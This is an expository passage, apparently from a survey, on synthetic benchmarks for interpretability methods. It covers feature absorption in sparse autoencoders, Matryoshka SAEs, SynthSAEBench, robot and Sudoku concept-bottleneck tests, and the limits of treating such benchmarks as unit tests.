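*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2025) describes a failure that occurs when features form a hierarchy. A latent for a general feature sometimes fails to fire when it should, because the latent for a more specific feature represents the general feature in its place. In one example, a latent that usually fired on words beginning with S did not fire on "short", which had its own latent.

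A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let d and r be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where d means "dog" and r means "what makes a dog a retriever". The activation is d for other dogs and d + r for retrievers. Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latents that fire on a retriever | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| d and r | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| d and (d + r)/√2 | 1 | √2 = 1.41 |

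The second dictionary is sparser, so training favors it, but its "dog" latent no longer fires on retrievers. If one dog in ten is a retriever, the latent misses 10% of dogs. The failure is easy to overlook because everything the latent does fire on is a dog.

This is possible because r entails d. If r could occur without d, the second dictionary would fail, because it would have to represent r by subtracting d from d + r, and an SAE can add its directions but usually cannot subtract them. A test in which the two features were independent would include cases of r without d, so it would not reveal this form of absorption.

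#### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the smaller ones. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the SAE to put general concepts in the smallest dictionary.

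In the example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "dog" latent. If the latent does not fire on a retriever, the squared error is 2, the squared length of d + r. If it fires with strength 1, the squared error is 1. Absorption therefore incurs a penalty that an ordinary SAE does not impose.

The remedy has the side effect of mixing features. If one in ten dogs is a retriever, the single direction that best reconstructs all the dogs tilts about 6 degrees from d towards r, because a slight tilt improves the reconstruction of retrievers and only slightly worsens that of other dogs. Chanin and other researchers later called this mixing "hedging" and reported that it occurs when features are correlated and an SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

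### Newer synthetic tests

Researchers who study SAEs and concept bottleneck models have begun to build artificial data in which concepts depend on each other or form a hierarchy. The labels are still exact, or the researchers at least know the true values behind them, which is not possible with real photographs or language models.

#### Controlled correlations between bird parts

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, and makes certain beaks and tails often occur together. Each beak has its most common tail 70% of the time and each of two others 15% of the time. If the four beaks are equally common, knowing the beak provides 0.38 bits of information about the tail. Every pairing still occurs, so the test removes independence but keeps complete support. Neither the beaks nor the tails form a hierarchy.

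#### Trees of features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and two features with the same parent never fire together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. The benchmark also adds weak correlations between features, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the features at the top of each tree as firing independently.

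Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE and measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature. They used the F1 score, which is 1 only if the latent fires exactly when the feature is present. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a maximum of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information was available. The researchers gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, reasoning that real language models also have more features than an SAE has latents.

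Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but were poor at recovering the true features. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. Good reconstruction is therefore an unreliable sign that an SAE has found the right concepts, even when every concept is a linear direction.

Researchers can also use synthetic features to test the scores themselves, much as Joshi and colleagues did for disentanglement. Chanin examined six scores used for SAEs on language models and recommended abandoning two of them. One of the two fell as training continued, and the other was, at some settings, negatively correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. Most of the scores also had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs, and only seven of 34 measurements could reliably distinguish four variants of a Matryoshka SAE.

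#### Robots and Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues built two benchmarks for concept bottleneck models. The first has pictures of two types of fictional robot, which a model must tell apart by their body parts. Seven parts have two options each, and there are six kinds of hand and ten kinds of foot, which makes 2⁷ × 6 × 10 = 7,680 robots. This is another full grid, but researchers can choose how often each robot appears, withhold some robots from training and add errors to the labels.

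The feet form a small hierarchy, with five subtypes of flat foot and five of pointy foot. Only the general category affects a robot's type. In one experiment, the training set had six of the ten subtypes and the test set had all ten. One model learned "flat or pointy" as a single concept, while another learned the six subtypes as separate concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced every predicted concept with its true value from the data set, so errors in recognising concepts could not affect the result:

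| Concepts | Accuracy on familiar feet | Accuracy on unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or pointy | 93% | 91% |
| Six subtypes | 92% | 77% |

For an unfamiliar foot, all six subtype concepts are false, so the second model cannot represent whether the foot is flat or pointy. Models that could pass additional information from the image to the final prediction did not solve the problem either. One of them encoded the foot's general category, but in a form it had not learned to use. A classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the category from the model's internal vectors with 99% accuracy, while classifiers trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90% on the same robots.

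Each of the six concepts is correct and distinct from the others, but the list omits their parent concepts. A score that checked only whether each listed concept had its own latent would not detect this failure.

The task in the second benchmark is to determine whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Its 27 concepts indicate whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. If all nine columns and eight of the rows are correct, the last row must be correct too, because each digit appears nine times on the board and the other eight rows contain eight of them. The concepts are therefore not independent and do not have complete support, although the rules are exact.

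#### What the tests drop and keep

| Test | Assumptions dropped | Assumptions kept |
|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds with linked parts | Independence | Every beak occurs with every tail; no hierarchy |
| Spaceshapes | Complete support; every factor is always present | Active factors are independent; exact labels; a tree |
| SynthSAEBench | Independence; complete support; every feature is always present | Linear features; exact labels; trees |
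| Robots | Equal frequencies; complete support in training; exact labels (all adjustable) | Every combination can exist; one object per image |
| Sudoku | Independence; complete support | Sharp rules; a fixed list of concepts |

The tests include no concepts with vague boundaries and, unlike WordNet, no concepts with more than one parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so they cannot set these quantities to realistic values.

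### The unit-test defence

Matthey and colleagues describe dSprites as a unit test, which suggests a reply to much of this criticism: failing the test is informative even though passing it proves little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly defend SynthSAEBench as a "controlled lower-bound test". They argue that an SAE has little hope on a real language model if it fails on data designed to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis.

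This reasoning holds only if the test is easier than the real task in every respect that matters to the method. For the β-VAE and FactorVAE, dSprites mostly meets that condition because its factors are independent, as these methods assume. If they fail to separate position from size on dSprites, they are unlikely to do better on data where large objects tend to be on the right.

For other methods, a full grid can be harder than real data. For example, a method that uses class labels to separate the other factors gets little help from the shape labels in dSprites. It could fail there and still work on photographs of birds, where shape and bill vary with species. A failure can also result from the labels, as with the orientation of squares.

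The defence also limits what researchers can do with a high score. A unit test produces a pass or a fail, but papers on disentanglement routinely rank methods by small differences in MIG or DCI. Skirzyński and colleagues say that their benchmarks are meant to "diagnose models rather than rank them". They expect a finding to apply to a real task if the mechanism behind it is present there too.

Träuble and colleagues found that VAEs mix correlated factors because an independent prior favors mixing them. CelebA's attributes are correlated, so the same prior also favors mixing makeup with lipstick. Separating shape from hue on 3D Shapes gives much less reason to expect that a model can separate "dog" from "animal", because no photograph can show a dog that is not an animal.
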